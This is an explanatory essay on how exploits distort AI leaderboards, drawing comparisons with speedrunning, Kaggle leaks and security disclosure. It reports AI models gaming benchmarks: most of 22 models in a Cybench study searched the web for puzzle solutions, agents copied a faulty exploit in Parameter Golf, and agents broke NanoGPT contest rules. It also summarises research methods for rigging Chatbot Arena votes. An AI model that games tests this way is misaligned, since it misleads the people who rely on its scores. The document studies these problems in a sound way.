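People with no connection to a developer can influence the ranking by voting dishonestly. Although the answers are anonymous, differences in wording often reveal which model wrote them. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang and colleagues identified a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy and simulated an attack on an offline copy of the leaderboard.

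Moving the second-place model to first took about 700 dishonest votes, and moving the fifth-place model to first took about 3,100. The main obstacle was encountering the target model, because the platform chooses which two models appear. To encounter it often enough, an attacker would have had to enter about 45,000 prompts in the first case and 206,000 in the second.

In simulations with 1.7 million past votes, Min and colleagues found a method that needed fewer votes. The platform calculates all ratings together, so a vote between two other models can affect the target's rank. For example, a vote against the model one place above the target helps the target overtake it. Because the attacker could use almost every battle, a few hundred votes were sometimes enough to raise the target's rank.

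On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to submit 100 votes to the live site, and it got past the checks for bots. It always voted for a tie, to avoid distorting the ranking. The site may have filtered these votes out later. In a separate simulation, they replaced 10% of past votes with random ones, and two of the three models they examined moved by five places. Careless voters could therefore distort a ranking without meaning to.

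Huang and colleagues warned Chatbot Arena about these attacks in August 2024, and Min and colleagues did so in September. The platform worked with Huang's team on defences such as logins and stronger bot checks. In July 2025 it tightened its filters for repeated prompts and for questions that try to reveal a model's identity, and in September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. The earlier estimates of an attack's cost are therefore out of date, and there seem to be no newer ones.

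No campaign to rig Chatbot Arena appears to have been proven. The platform stated in Huang and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempts. An anonymous internet user later claimed to have rigged votes with a script and made money betting on the ranking. The platform replied that a simple script would not get past its defences.

Bettors do have a motive to manipulate the leaderboard, however. In January 2025, the betting site Polymarket was using it to settle a bet on the top AI model (Mousterou, 2025). In *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, the security vendor Castle describes a current bet on which company will lead Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. A bettor needs to change the ranking only briefly. In June 2026, a song topped Spotify's daily US chart, and another betting site, Kalshi, settled a bet on it before Spotify removed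 more than 500,000 artificial streams. There is no proof that a bettor was behind the streams.

### An exploit that only some entrants know about

Knowledge of private testing spread less evenly than knowledge of the n-gram cache, which anyone could learn about by reading the Parameter Golf entries. In November 2024, Cohere asked Chatbot Arena's organisers why visitors saw its model less often than other models, and learned in those discussions that some developers were testing several versions at once. Singh and colleagues concluded that the platform had an unstated policy favouring a few companies.

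LMArena disputes this, saying that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. But it also promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several versions, so the published rules had evidently not made this clear, even if the permission had applied to everyone from the start.

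The two sides also disagree about who benefited from the arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of it. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Most of this difference comes from whether "open" includes models with only open weights. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for open-weight models, for a total of 38.6%.

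If every entrant tested 27 equally good versions, each would gain about 20 points, and the average gaps between them would stay the same. Luck would matter less, because the best of 27 ratings has a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with 10 for a single rating. The main drawback is that visitors would have to cast about 32,000 votes for each released model instead of 1,200.

If only some entrants do this, they move ahead of the rest. Places near the top are about three points apart, so an extra 20 points moves an entrant up roughly seven places. Entrants who do not know about the practice cannot copy it and are unlikely to report it. Rivals see only a high rating and have no code to inspect.

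Arena's current rules give every developer the same permission to test models, but not every developer has 27 versions to test. LMArena says larger labs submit more models because they develop more. A university group with a single model cannot choose the best of several versions, and readers who compare its rating with a large company's cannot see how many versions the company tried first.

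## How much does a leaderboard tell once some entrants use an exploit?

Private testing on Arena distorts the ranking mainly when only some developers do it. The number of entrants using an exploit matters for other exploits too, and a simple mathematical model shows how much.

### A model of lost signal

Suppose an entrant's score equals its skill, plus a bonus *b* if it uses the exploit. Skill has a standard deviation of *s*, and a share *p* of entrants use the exploit regardless of skill. The bonus then has a variance of *b*²*p*(1 − *p*). It is unrelated to skill, so the two variances add up, and the correlation between score and skill is

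*s* / √(*s*² + *b*²*p*(1 − *p*)).

A correlation of 1 means the ranking matches skill perfectly, and 0 means scores don't predict skill. The table uses *s* = 10 and *b* = 30. Its last column gives the share of all pairs of entrants in which the less skilled one ranks higher, assuming skill follows a bell curve.

| Share using the exploit | Correlation of score with skill | Average inflation in points | Pairs in the wrong order |
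|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.74 | 3 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 15 | 24% |
| 90% | 0.74 | 27 | 9% |
| 100% | 1 | 30 | 0% |

The ranking is least accurate when half the entrants use the exploit, and it recovers completely when all of them do. The scores, however, become more inflated as more entrants use it. At full adoption, a reader could rely on the ranking to choose between two models, but would overestimate both by 30 points when judging whether either is good enough for a job.

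A bonus of 30 is three times the spread in skill, so the scores would form two visible clusters. Readers of the Parameter Golf queue could see such a gap between the cache entries and the neural ones. A bonus of 10 distorts the ranking less (the correlation is 0.89 when half the entrants use the exploit), but it leaves no gap to alert readers.

### What changes if the assumptions do

How well scores reflect skill depends heavily on who uses the exploit. If only the less skilled half of entrants use it, the correlation between score and skill falls from 0.55 to −0.21, so a higher score becomes a sign of lower skill. If only the more skilled half use it, the correlation is 0.92. In Berentsen's doping model, both favourites and underdogs have reasons to cheat, so a platform cannot tell how misleading its ranking is from the number of exploit users alone.

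One exploiter among 100 entrants barely affects the correlation, which is still 0.96. But the best of 100 entrants is typically about 25 points above average, so an entrant of average skill with a 30-point bonus from the exploit would take first place almost nine times out of ten. A leaderboard can therefore be accurate overall but wrong about the winner. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes an exploit of arena rankings in which a developer adds ten copies of another model whose presence helps its own model's ranking. This raised one model from 19th place to 4th, although gains of one to seven places were more typical.

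Entrants may also differ in how much they gain from the exploit. If the bonus averages 30 points with a standard deviation of 10, the correlation is 0.71 instead of 1 when every entrant uses the exploit. With a standard deviation of 20, it is 0.45. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this problem in economic theory. Its agents differ in how they would naturally behave and in "gaming ability", which determines how easily they can improve on that behavior. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about the agents' gaming ability and less about their natural behavior. By this reasoning, a leaderboard that becomes more important to developers may become less informative even if everyone knows the same tricks.

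Exploits may also help most on tasks the entrant cannot solve. Gui found that models searched for existing answers mostly on the hardest problems. Suppose that every entrant finds the answers to 80% of the tasks it would otherwise fail. An entrant that can solve 50% then scores 90%, and one that can solve 60% scores 92%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from ten points to two, which chance can easily hide. On a test with 100 tasks, the correlation between score and skill would fall from about 0.89 to 0.55. If the exploit solved every task, all entrants would score 100% and the leaderboard could not rank them.

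### The cost to honest entrants

Exploits also make honest high scores less credible. Suppose 100 of 1,000 entrants use an exploit, and 80% of them score above 90, compared with 5% of the 900 honest entrants. Then 80 exploiters and 45 honest entrants score above 90, so the chance that an entrant with such a score is honest is 45/125, or 36%, even though 90% of all entrants are honest.

The chance that a high score is honest would be 86% if only 1% of entrants used the exploit, and 6% if half did. An honest entrant cannot fix this by scoring higher, because a higher score may look even more suspicious. Audits help more, because removing three quarters of the high-scoring exploiters and no honest entrants would raise the chance that a remaining high score was honest from 36% to 69%.

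### Cheated and clean passes on Cybench

Almost every model used exploits in an experiment by the security company Dreadnode. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench, the hacking test whose solutions are on the web. The models had web access, and their first-round instructions did not mention cheating. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked every log, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

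The models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. That means 37% of the passes involved cheating, far more than the 3.4% in the earlier audit of Cybench logs. Part of the difference is that Kouremetis and colleagues defined cheating more broadly. They counted a pass as cheated if the model had searched for the puzzle or its competition by name, even if the search had not clearly produced the answer.

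Cheating affected the models' ranking less than their overall scores. Total passes and clean passes have a correlation of 0.89 across the 22 models. This resembles the case of full adoption with unequal gains, since 21 of the 22 models cheated. The standard deviation between models is 4.3 tasks for clean passes and 2.8 for cheated passes. If clean and cheated passes were unrelated, the formula would give a correlation of 0.84 between total and clean passes. The actual figure is a little higher because models with more clean passes also tended to have more cheated ones.

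A few models' scores fell sharply when only clean passes were counted. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 tied for second place with 19 passes, but only 8 were clean, which would put it eighth. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 10 passes, of which 2 were clean. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each test only once and estimate that chance alone can change a model's score by about four tasks. These two drops are therefore too large to be noise, but many smaller ones could be.

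Counting only clean passes does not reliably measure skill, however. In a second round, models were instructed to solve the puzzles legitimately and not to search for solutions. Opus 4.8 then had 20 clean passes, the most of any model, so it could evidently have solved many of the puzzles it had cheated on.

For the 21 models with valid results in both of the first two rounds, cheated passes fell from 75 to 30, but total passes only fell from 205 to 204. In a third round, where models were warned that cheating meant automatic failure, all 22 models together passed 36.6% of the tasks, or 34.4% without the cheated passes. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap in the first round to cheating. Judging by the later rounds, cheating raised the pass rate by perhaps five to seven points, and the other cheated passes were on puzzles the models could have solved anyway.

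First-round totals, including cheated passes, correlate more strongly with second-round clean passes (0.86) than first-round clean passes do (0.72). Much of that difference is due to Opus 4.8, so it may not hold for other models. The difference is still a reason to rerun a test with the exploit blocked instead of just subtracting the cheated passes.

### Cursor's ordinary and strict harnesses

Cursor reran its tests with a strict harness that blocked access to each project's history and most of the internet. Jain published the results for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covered 18 configurations of six models at various effort settings. Scores fell by four points on average. The table shows some of these results.

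| Model and effort setting | Ordinary harness | Strict harness | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1st, then 1st |
| Opus 4.8 (high) | 83.1% | 79.3% | 5th, then 4th |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.5% | 74.4% | 8th, then 14th |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9th, then 18th |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10th, then 11th |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15th, then 8th |

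The same seven configurations took the top seven places in both harnesses, and only fourth and fifth place swapped. The order changed much more below them, where all 11 ordinary scores lie within about four points of each other. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, dropped from ninth to last, and Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting rose seven places because its score barely fell. Across all 18 configurations, the rank correlation between the two harnesses is 0.76. Some of the reshuffling may be due to chance, since many of the middle scores are less than a point apart.

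The exploit also distorted the gaps between scores even where the ranking stayed the same. Raising Opus 4.8 from high to maximum effort added eight points in the ordinary harness but fewer than three in the strict one, so a customer relying on the ordinary scores to decide whether to pay for the extra computing would have overestimated the benefit. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0% in the strict harness and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, which widened Opus's lead from 12 points to 19.

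A strict score is not a perfect measure of skill either. Blocking the web also stops a model from reading documentation, so the drop in score may overstate the exploit's effect. The tasks can be faulty too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken.

### Does the order recover if everyone gets the same help?

In the Cybench and Cursor tests, nearly all the models could use the exploit, but they gained different amounts from it. Evidence of what happens when all models gain equally is harder to find. The closest test concerns familiarity with a task, which helps some models more than others because their developers trained them on similar problems.

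*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) used reinforcement learning to give each model the same kind of preparation before the test. The models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of mathematical word problems, then agreed much more closely. Rankings on another pair of tests, which had already agreed, still agreed afterwards. This fits the prediction that equal help restores the order, but two rankings can also agree because they share a bias. Preparation for a type of task may also improve real skill, which an exploit does not.

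Whether developers gain equally also affects how well researchers can detect gaming in published scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulty together from many tests. It compares estimates from benchmarks that developers may have optimised for with estimates from other benchmarks. The differences were not much larger than those from random splits, so there was no statistically significant evidence of gaming. This is some reassurance that the rankings are not badly wrong overall. But if all developers had gained equally on a benchmark, the method would probably have treated the benchmark as easier than it was and found no difference. It could also miss a single exploiter.

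### How many tasks must a developer game to reach the top?

Many leaderboards combine scores from dozens of tasks, and the method they use affects how easily one exploiter can win. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats each task as a voter that ranks the models. Training a model on the answers to a task then corresponds to bribing a voter to move that model up. The paper calculates the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to game this way to put a given model first.

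With a simple average, the developer gains most by choosing the tasks where the model has the most room to improve. Suppose a model's average across a benchmark's 57 subjects is ten points behind the leader's. The model needs 570 more points in total to catch up, which it can get from its ten weakest subjects if it can gain 57 points in each.

Gordienko and colleagues compared four ways of combining the tasks:

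- The mean and the median use each model's scores directly.
- Pairwise majority puts a model first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks.
- Mean win rate works out what share of the models a model matches or beats on each task, and then averages those shares.

They applied these rules to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 22 models, and to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, with 4,507 models. The table gives the number of tasks for the median model.

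| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is hardest to game because it limits what a developer can gain on one task. Raising a score from 40% to 100% on a task counts for no more than raising it to just above the best rival's. But adding or removing one model can change the order of two others. That was one reason HELM, a benchmark project at Stanford, chose mean scores over mean win rate for a new leaderboard in 2025.

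These figures describe a typical model, but strong models need fewer tasks. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could reach first place by gaming five or fewer subjects when ranked by the mean, and one could when ranked by mean win rate. The calculation also assumes that a gamed task always yields a perfect score and that training on it never harms performance elsewhere, which makes gaming look easier than it is. But it also assumes that developers must game each task separately. A flaw in a shared harness can raise scores on every task at once, and then none of the four rules offers much protection.

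### Do readers discount the rankings?

Exploits would do less harm if readers already allowed for them. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students. All eight distrusted leaderboards to some degree, and seven knew that developers could game fixed benchmarks. The paper reports that all eight still used rankings as "weak priors", or rough starting points for narrowing the choice. This probably overstates their use of rankings, because five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and only three described using one to filter models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues.

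Treating a ranking as a weak prior is sensible. In the model where half the entrants use the exploit, the best straight-line estimate converts a 10-point lead in score into a lead of about three points in skill. But a reader who distrusts every score equally still can't tell which of two entrants used the exploit. Subtracting the same amount from every score corrects the average without changing the order. The researchers also distrusted some rankings more than others. All eight preferred voting arenas to fixed benchmarks, although five mentioned that people could manipulate the votes.

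To discount scores individually, readers need information about each entry. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes audit results, checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks if one exists. The second score would show which entrants depend on the faulty tasks. For exploits that work on every task, such as looking up fixes on the web, the second score would have to come from a rerun with the exploit blocked.

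## What happens where everyone may copy an exploit, as in speedrunning?

A ranking can recover once every entrant uses the same exploit. Speedrunners, who try to finish a video game as fast as possible, have kept records on roughly that principle for about two decades. They upload videos of their attempts, volunteer moderators check them, and a public table lists the times. Speedrun.com, the main site, hosted tables for more than 20,000 games by July 2021.

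Many speedrunning records depend on glitches, errors in a game's programming that let a player skip or shorten part of it. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (2024), a study that classifies glitches in old games, describes one that makes the game run its closing credits before the player has completed a single level. Using it would be an exploit if the time were meant to measure how well somebody plays the game as its designers intended. Speedrunners have chosen a different goal, and *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (2025) notes that they look for glitches on purpose and share them with other runners.

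### From a glitch to a standard technique

Speedrunners were not always free to use exploits. Twin Galaxies, which kept the early records for *Super Mario Bros.* (1985), banned glitches. Speed Demos Archive, a rival site, allowed them, and in 2007 Andrew Gardikis used two in a run there that finished the game in 5:00.355.

The flagpole glitch shows how a new technique spreads under such rules. Most levels end when Mario grabs a flagpole, and the game waits for the flag to come down. The glitch skips that wait. The game starts the next level only at fixed moments about 0.35 seconds apart, so finishing faster saves time only in whole intervals.

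The glitch was already known from tool-assisted runs, in which software feeds the game a prepared sequence of button presses, but runners thought nobody could perform it in real time. Then Chris Milling, who hunts for glitches under the name sockfolder, worked out a new way to do it consistently, which appeared on YouTube in September 2016. The table shows the record before that and some of the records that followed.

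| Date | Runner | Record | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | darbian | 4:57.260 | Last record before the new method |
| October 2016 | Kosmic | 4:57.194 | Flagpole glitch in two levels |
| Two days later | darbian | 4:56.878 | Avoided a slip that had cost Kosmic one interval |
| 20 October 2017 | darbian | 4:56.528 | Flagpole glitch in one more level |
| 7 April 2021 | Niftski | 4:54.948 | Flagpole glitch in another level, and faster acceleration |

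In April 2016, darbian said he had reached his potential in the game. Within six months, the new method made the record beatable again, and Kosmic led for just two days because darbian knew the same trick. The October 2017 gain of 0.350 seconds was exactly one interval.

In 2012 a runner called Zfg used a glitch in *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* that takes the player from the first dungeon straight to the last. His time of 34:59 was almost 12 minutes faster than the previous record. Other runners adopted the route, and they and Zfg kept lowering the time.

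### Separate tables for separate rules

Speedrunners divide each game into categories, each with its own rules and leaderboard. "Any%" means reaching the end by any route, usually with glitches allowed. "100%" requires completing everything in the game, and "glitchless" bans glitches. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the any% record is 4:54.299 and the glitchless record is 5:02.685.

A single table would be useless to glitchless runners. Even the fastest tool-assisted run without glitches takes 5:02.485, which is slower than Gardikis's 2007 run, so better play alone could not close the gap. With two tables, glitchless runners compete only with others who accept the same limits, and readers know which rules each run followed.

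The any% table also stays informative because runners who know a glitch still need the skill to perform it. Runners often need thousands of attempts to beat their own best time, and some tricks fail so often that even leading runners have left them out. In June 2014 a runner called Blubbler took the record with one new glitch but chose to skip a difficult shortcut that Gardikis had used. Nobody set a record using both until January 2016. Most exploits of AI benchmarks require much less skill. For example, an agent that finds the original fix in a project's history only has to copy it.

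Players who are good with glitches may also be good without them. Niftski, for example, holds both the any% and the glitchless records. But one exceptional player is weak evidence, and the two skills might not go together in a game where a glitch skips nearly everything.

Even in speedrunning, the gaps between the top runners shrink as everyone learns the same tricks. The any% record is now two frames, or about 0.03 seconds, slower than the time runners believe is perfect. Since 2023 the best runners have been able to match the perfect run in every level except the last, so new records depend on that level.

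Communities also have to agree on what counts as a glitch. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021), which reviews research on the subject, finds disagreement among scholars and runners, and reports that the scholar Ricksand has questioned how communities arrive at their rules. Glitchless categories rely largely on what the designers intended, so they share a problem with CAISI's definition of cheating, which is hard to apply to a benchmark whose makers never wrote down their intentions.

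A complaint on Speedrun.com, *8bitluigi used a glitch in his run*, alleged that a runner in a glitchless category had used a controller setting that made the game's timer start late. The runner had already explained the trick in a video, so he was accused only of using it in the wrong category, not of hiding it. Unlike a shortcut through a level, a late timer changes the measurement without changing the performance, as a flaw in an AI scoring harness does.

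Competitors who make the rules can have conflicts of interest. In February 2026, moderators of *Super Mario Bros.* proposed banning switching between controllers during a run, which they had allowed since October 2025. They consulted Niftski and averge11, the two leading runners who used the method, and the ban passed. Niftski then accused averge11 of rigging the vote against him. After further comments from other runners, the moderators reversed the ban in July.

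### Secret techniques and faked runs

A runner who discovers a trick can keep it secret until they set a record with it. The video then shows everyone how the trick works, so the advantage lasts only until rivals learn it. Secrets could last longer under Twin Galaxies because the site often did not release the videos. Other runners could not tell how a record was set, and techniques developed more slowly. Speed Demos Archive set out to solve this, and live streaming has since made secrecy even harder. Kotaku describes runners who swap strategies on forums and stream both their practice and their record attempts.

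Prize money gives runners a reason to hold tricks back, though nobody seems to have counted how often they still do. Some runners criticised the Global Speedrun Association, which organised tournaments, saying that cash prizes discourage people from working together.

A recent bounty did not visibly lead runners to hold back. On 30 September 2025, a furniture maker offered $5,000 and a table to whoever held the *Super Mario Bros.* record on 1 January. Niftski set public records on 9 and 23 October, and averge11 beat them on 18 December and won, even though waiting until the last day might have been the best strategy. This is a weak test, since the runners already knew the whole route and had no new trick to hide.

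Runners treat a faked run differently from a glitch. A glitch works on everyone's copy of the game, so others can repeat it and judge how hard it is. In *Spelunky*, which generates new levels for each attempt, an unknown player called BarryMode posted a time of 2:30 that stood for more than eight years. Retroware reports that he had modified the game so that he could replay the same levels until he perfected them, and then joined the clips into one video.

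According to PC Gamer's *Spelunky world-record speedrun exposed as a fraud after 8 years*, experienced runners had spent years trying to beat that time. People had been suspicious for much of this period, partly because nobody in the community knew BarryMode. He eventually apologised and removed the video. The game's designer, Derek Yu, told Vice in *Spelunky Fans Expose 8 Year World Record Holder as a Cheater* that runners deserve proper credit for being the first to do something in the game.

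The case also shows that a video can reveal which technique a runner used but cannot guarantee that the software was unmodified. Terminal-Bench makes a similar distinction when it treats altering the benchmark as worse than a model's use of a loophole.

### Can a sudden jump reveal an exploit?

If glitches cause sudden jumps in records, a platform might look for similar jumps in AI scores. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,731 records in 25 speedrunning categories. They found that improvements shrink in a regular way. If *R* is the record time and *t* counts the records so far, the typical improvement follows

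log(*R*ₜ / *R*ₜ₊₁) ≈ *A* · *t*^β.

In the fit to the first 50 records of each category, β averages −0.93 and *A* is about 0.083. The first improvement therefore typically cuts the time by about 8%, the tenth by 1% and the fortieth by 0.3%.

Individual improvements vary widely around this curve: 95% of them should fall between about one seventh and seven times the typical size. Only a few of the 25 categories switched from slow progress to a clearly faster phase, and none did so twice. Erdil and Sevilla did not examine what caused these switches. Many glitches, like the one at the flagpole, save so little time that they look like ordinary progress.

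They applied a similar model to 435 machine learning benchmarks with 1,552 improvements in total. Gains shrank there too, but more slowly, with a β of about −0.5. They took this as a sign that the benchmarks were far from their limits, although their data end in November 2021 and much has changed since. In this model, roughly one in 50 improvements should be ten times larger than recent ones.

An unusually large gain is a good reason to inspect an entry, but not enough to reject it. The first n-gram caches in Parameter Golf would have stood out because they improved the score by many times the contest's usual step. A real discovery could stand out in the same way, and this check would miss a small exploit.

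### A leak that Kaggle left open

Machine learning contests have sometimes allowed an exploit, as speedrunners do. Kaggle, which hosts such contests, gives entrants data with the answers included and asks them to predict the answers for a separate test set. During the contest, it shows a public ranking based on part of the test set, but a hidden ranking based on the rest decides the result. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains that this protects against entrants who tune their models to the public part.

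The hidden ranking does not help when the same flaw affects both parts. In 2018 the bank Santander offered $60,000 in prizes for predicting the value of customers' transactions. It had removed the names of the roughly 5,000 data columns and shuffled the columns and rows. Scores measured the typical error on a logarithmic scale, so lower was better. Muir (2019), one of the entrants, recalls in the talk *Beating The Best* that a single competitor suddenly reached 0.70 while hundreds of others were at 1.6 to 1.7.

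The shuffled table contained customers' histories. Muir found that many rows were the same history at different dates, with the values shifted sideways. For example, with the newest value first, one row might be 5, 8, 3 and another 9, 7, 5, 8, 3. The second row is the same history two steps later. Entrants had to predict the value two steps ahead, so the answer for the first row was 9. They could restore the order of the columns, match the rows, and read off many answers without predicting anything.

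Kaggle acknowledged a possible leak and announced that Santander had decided to continue the contest "as is". Entrants published programs that used the leak, and others adopted them. Muir saw clusters of teams move in the distribution of scores as new programs came out. Kaggle's standard rules encourage this spread because they forbid teams to share code privately but let them publish it for all entrants.

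By the end, at least a tenth of the 4,484 teams had beaten 0.70, the score that had at first looked impossible. CLIST, a site that collects contest results, lists the team in 36th place at 0.53 and another entrant in 469th place at 0.60. By comparison, most versions of *This is an open solution to the Santander Value Prediction Challenge*, a public collection of ordinary models, scored between 1.38 and 1.43. An error of 1.4 means that a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of about four, and an error of 0.53 by a factor of 1.7.

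The final ranking largely measured how well teams had undone Santander's shuffling of its data and used what they found. That takes skill, and the leading teams probably had plenty, but the bank already knew the original order. It also could not use the matched rows to forecast a customer's next transaction, because the later row would not exist yet. *The Kaggle Book* (Massaron and Banachewicz, 2022) describes this as the general problem with leaks, since solutions that rely on them rank high but are useless or second-best for the sponsor.

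The leak's one lasting benefit was to show that the data were less anonymous than the bank had assumed. Guts (2018), in *Target Leakage in Machine Learning*, uses the contest to warn that removing column names does not anonymise data.

### When the host removes the scores instead

The trading firm DRW, another Kaggle host, asked entrants to predict cryptocurrency price movements and scored them by the correlation between prediction and result, where 1 is perfect. Unlike the previous host, DRW cancelled all scores after some malpractice and issued new data, according to an entrant's forum post, *95% Accuracy notebooks in the recent DRW Crypto Market Prediction Kaggle Comptetition*. Very high scores soon returned. One public program that combined earlier submissions reached about 0.95, and 260 entrants were above 0.90.

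The entrant's own best attempt had scored 0.07. After the contest, the highest score on the table was about 0.16, apparently because the organisers had deleted much higher ones. The remaining scores were far more believable, but the removals took two rounds, and for a while honest entrants didn't know what a good score was.

Allowing teams to use a leak restores fair competition only if everyone learns of it. In another Kaggle contest, on predicting earthquakes, a research paper had described the test data, and only a few teams found the paper. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, list this among many leaks from more than a decade of Kaggle contests. Their other examples include a search for alien signals in which the file dates revealed the answers. They conclude that teams will exploit anything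 that helps them on the leaderboard, knowingly or not. They still recommend contests as the best way to evaluate AI, because each brings new tasks and a community that looks hard for flaws. All of them had worked at Kaggle, but their list of its failures is unusually frank.

### Copying in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun takes its name and much of its culture from video games. Entrants race to train a small language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100 chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn. The code for each record is public, and the project's page, *modded-nanogpt*, gives the commands for rerunning the current one.

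Entrants are meant to start from the latest record and improve it. The records build on one another consistently enough that *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) uses 19 of them to test AI agents. The agent receives one record's program and has to reproduce the next improvement.

AI agents depend on this sharing as much as people do. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked for about two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. Its program built on methods that human entrants had published during the contest. When the instructions allowed only new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

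Free copying speeds up progress if the score is sound, but otherwise it spreads errors. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a method that reaches the target in fewer steps does train the model in fewer steps, whoever invented it. Agents also copied freely in Parameter Golf, but the n-gram cache they copied was faulty.

The NanoGPT speedrun still needs rules against exploits. Training starts from random numbers, so an entrant could repeat a run until it got a lucky result. If a method reaches the target by chance one time in 20, an entrant who tries 20 starting points has a 64% chance of at least one success. The contest therefore requires results to clear a statistical margin. One of Opus's candidates, at 2,950 steps, was based on 31 runs. Prime Intellect's staff also intervened when the agents broke the contest's rules.

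### Where the comparison with AI leaderboards fails

Speedrunning times only need to show who finished a game fastest under a category's rules. Nobody uses an any% record to predict how the runner would do in another game or how long an ordinary player would take to finish this one. If every runner adopts a glitch that saves ten minutes, the times fall by ten minutes without misleading anyone.

People use AI scores to predict how a system will perform outside the test. Santander wanted a model for future customers, and a company reading a programming benchmark wants to know how a system will perform on its own code. *tsdataleaks* (2024), which introduces software for finding leaks in forecasting contests, points out that models using a leak look highly accurate inside the contest but become inaccurate outside it.

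The NanoGPT speedrun lies between the two. Its times are real, but a trick that speeds up a model of 124 million parameters may do nothing for one a thousand times larger. Anyone who wants to use it at that scale has to test it again.

AI platforms could still borrow speedrunning's categories. A programming benchmark could have one table for agents with full access to the web and the project's history, and another for agents in a sealed container. Cursor's ordinary and strict harnesses already amount to this. Entrants would have less reason to hide a shortcut if one table allowed it, and readers could see how much it raised scores.

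The sealed table would need better enforcement than a written rule. Speedrun moderators can watch a whole run in minutes and usually know the game's glitches well, but a reviewer of AI logs may face thousands of long runs and a method nobody has seen before. A category also helps only the people who know about it. Followers of *Super Mario Bros.* records know that runners use glitches. A company, however, could advertise its score from the open table without naming the category, and few customers would think to ask.

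## What does software security show about publishing flaws?

A speedrunner who publishes a glitch harms nobody outside the game, but publishing a security flaw can help criminals break into the computers of people who have never heard of the flaw. Security researchers have argued for decades about when to publish, and some of their disagreements can be checked against data.

### From full disclosure to deadlines

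A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse software, for example by running their own code on somebody else's computer. In security, "exploit" means code that takes advantage of such a flaw, which differs from its meaning for leaderboards.

Someone who finds a vulnerability can publish all the details immediately, which is called full disclosure. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) before telling the public. The finder can also stay silent, as an intelligence agency does when it wants to use the flaw itself.

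In the 1990s, researchers who were tired of waiting for vendors to fix flaws set up public mailing lists for full disclosure. Coordinated disclosure avoids giving attackers a head start, but in its older form the vendor chose the publication date. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that its researchers worked this way for over a decade. Many flaws took more than six months to fix, and some were never fixed.

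The team now gives vendors 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor releases one in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can update. It may allow 14 extra days if the vendor commits to releasing a fix in that time. The table shows how the rules work, counting from the day of the report.

| What the vendor does | When the details come out |
|---|---|
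| Releases a fix on day 20 | Day 50 |
| Releases a fix on day 85 | Day 115 |
| Gets the extension and releases a fix on day 100 | Day 120 at the latest |
| Has no fix due by day 104 | Day 90 |
| Refuses to fix the flaw | After the refusal |

If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. Google had made exceptions in only 10 of 2,103 cases by July 2025. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, which took 216 days.

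On 29 July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of early notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, explains that it is meant to shorten what the team calls the upstream patch gap. For instance, after a chip maker fixes its driver, phone owners stay exposed until the phone maker includes the new driver in an update. With early notice, the phone maker knows that a fix should be on its way.

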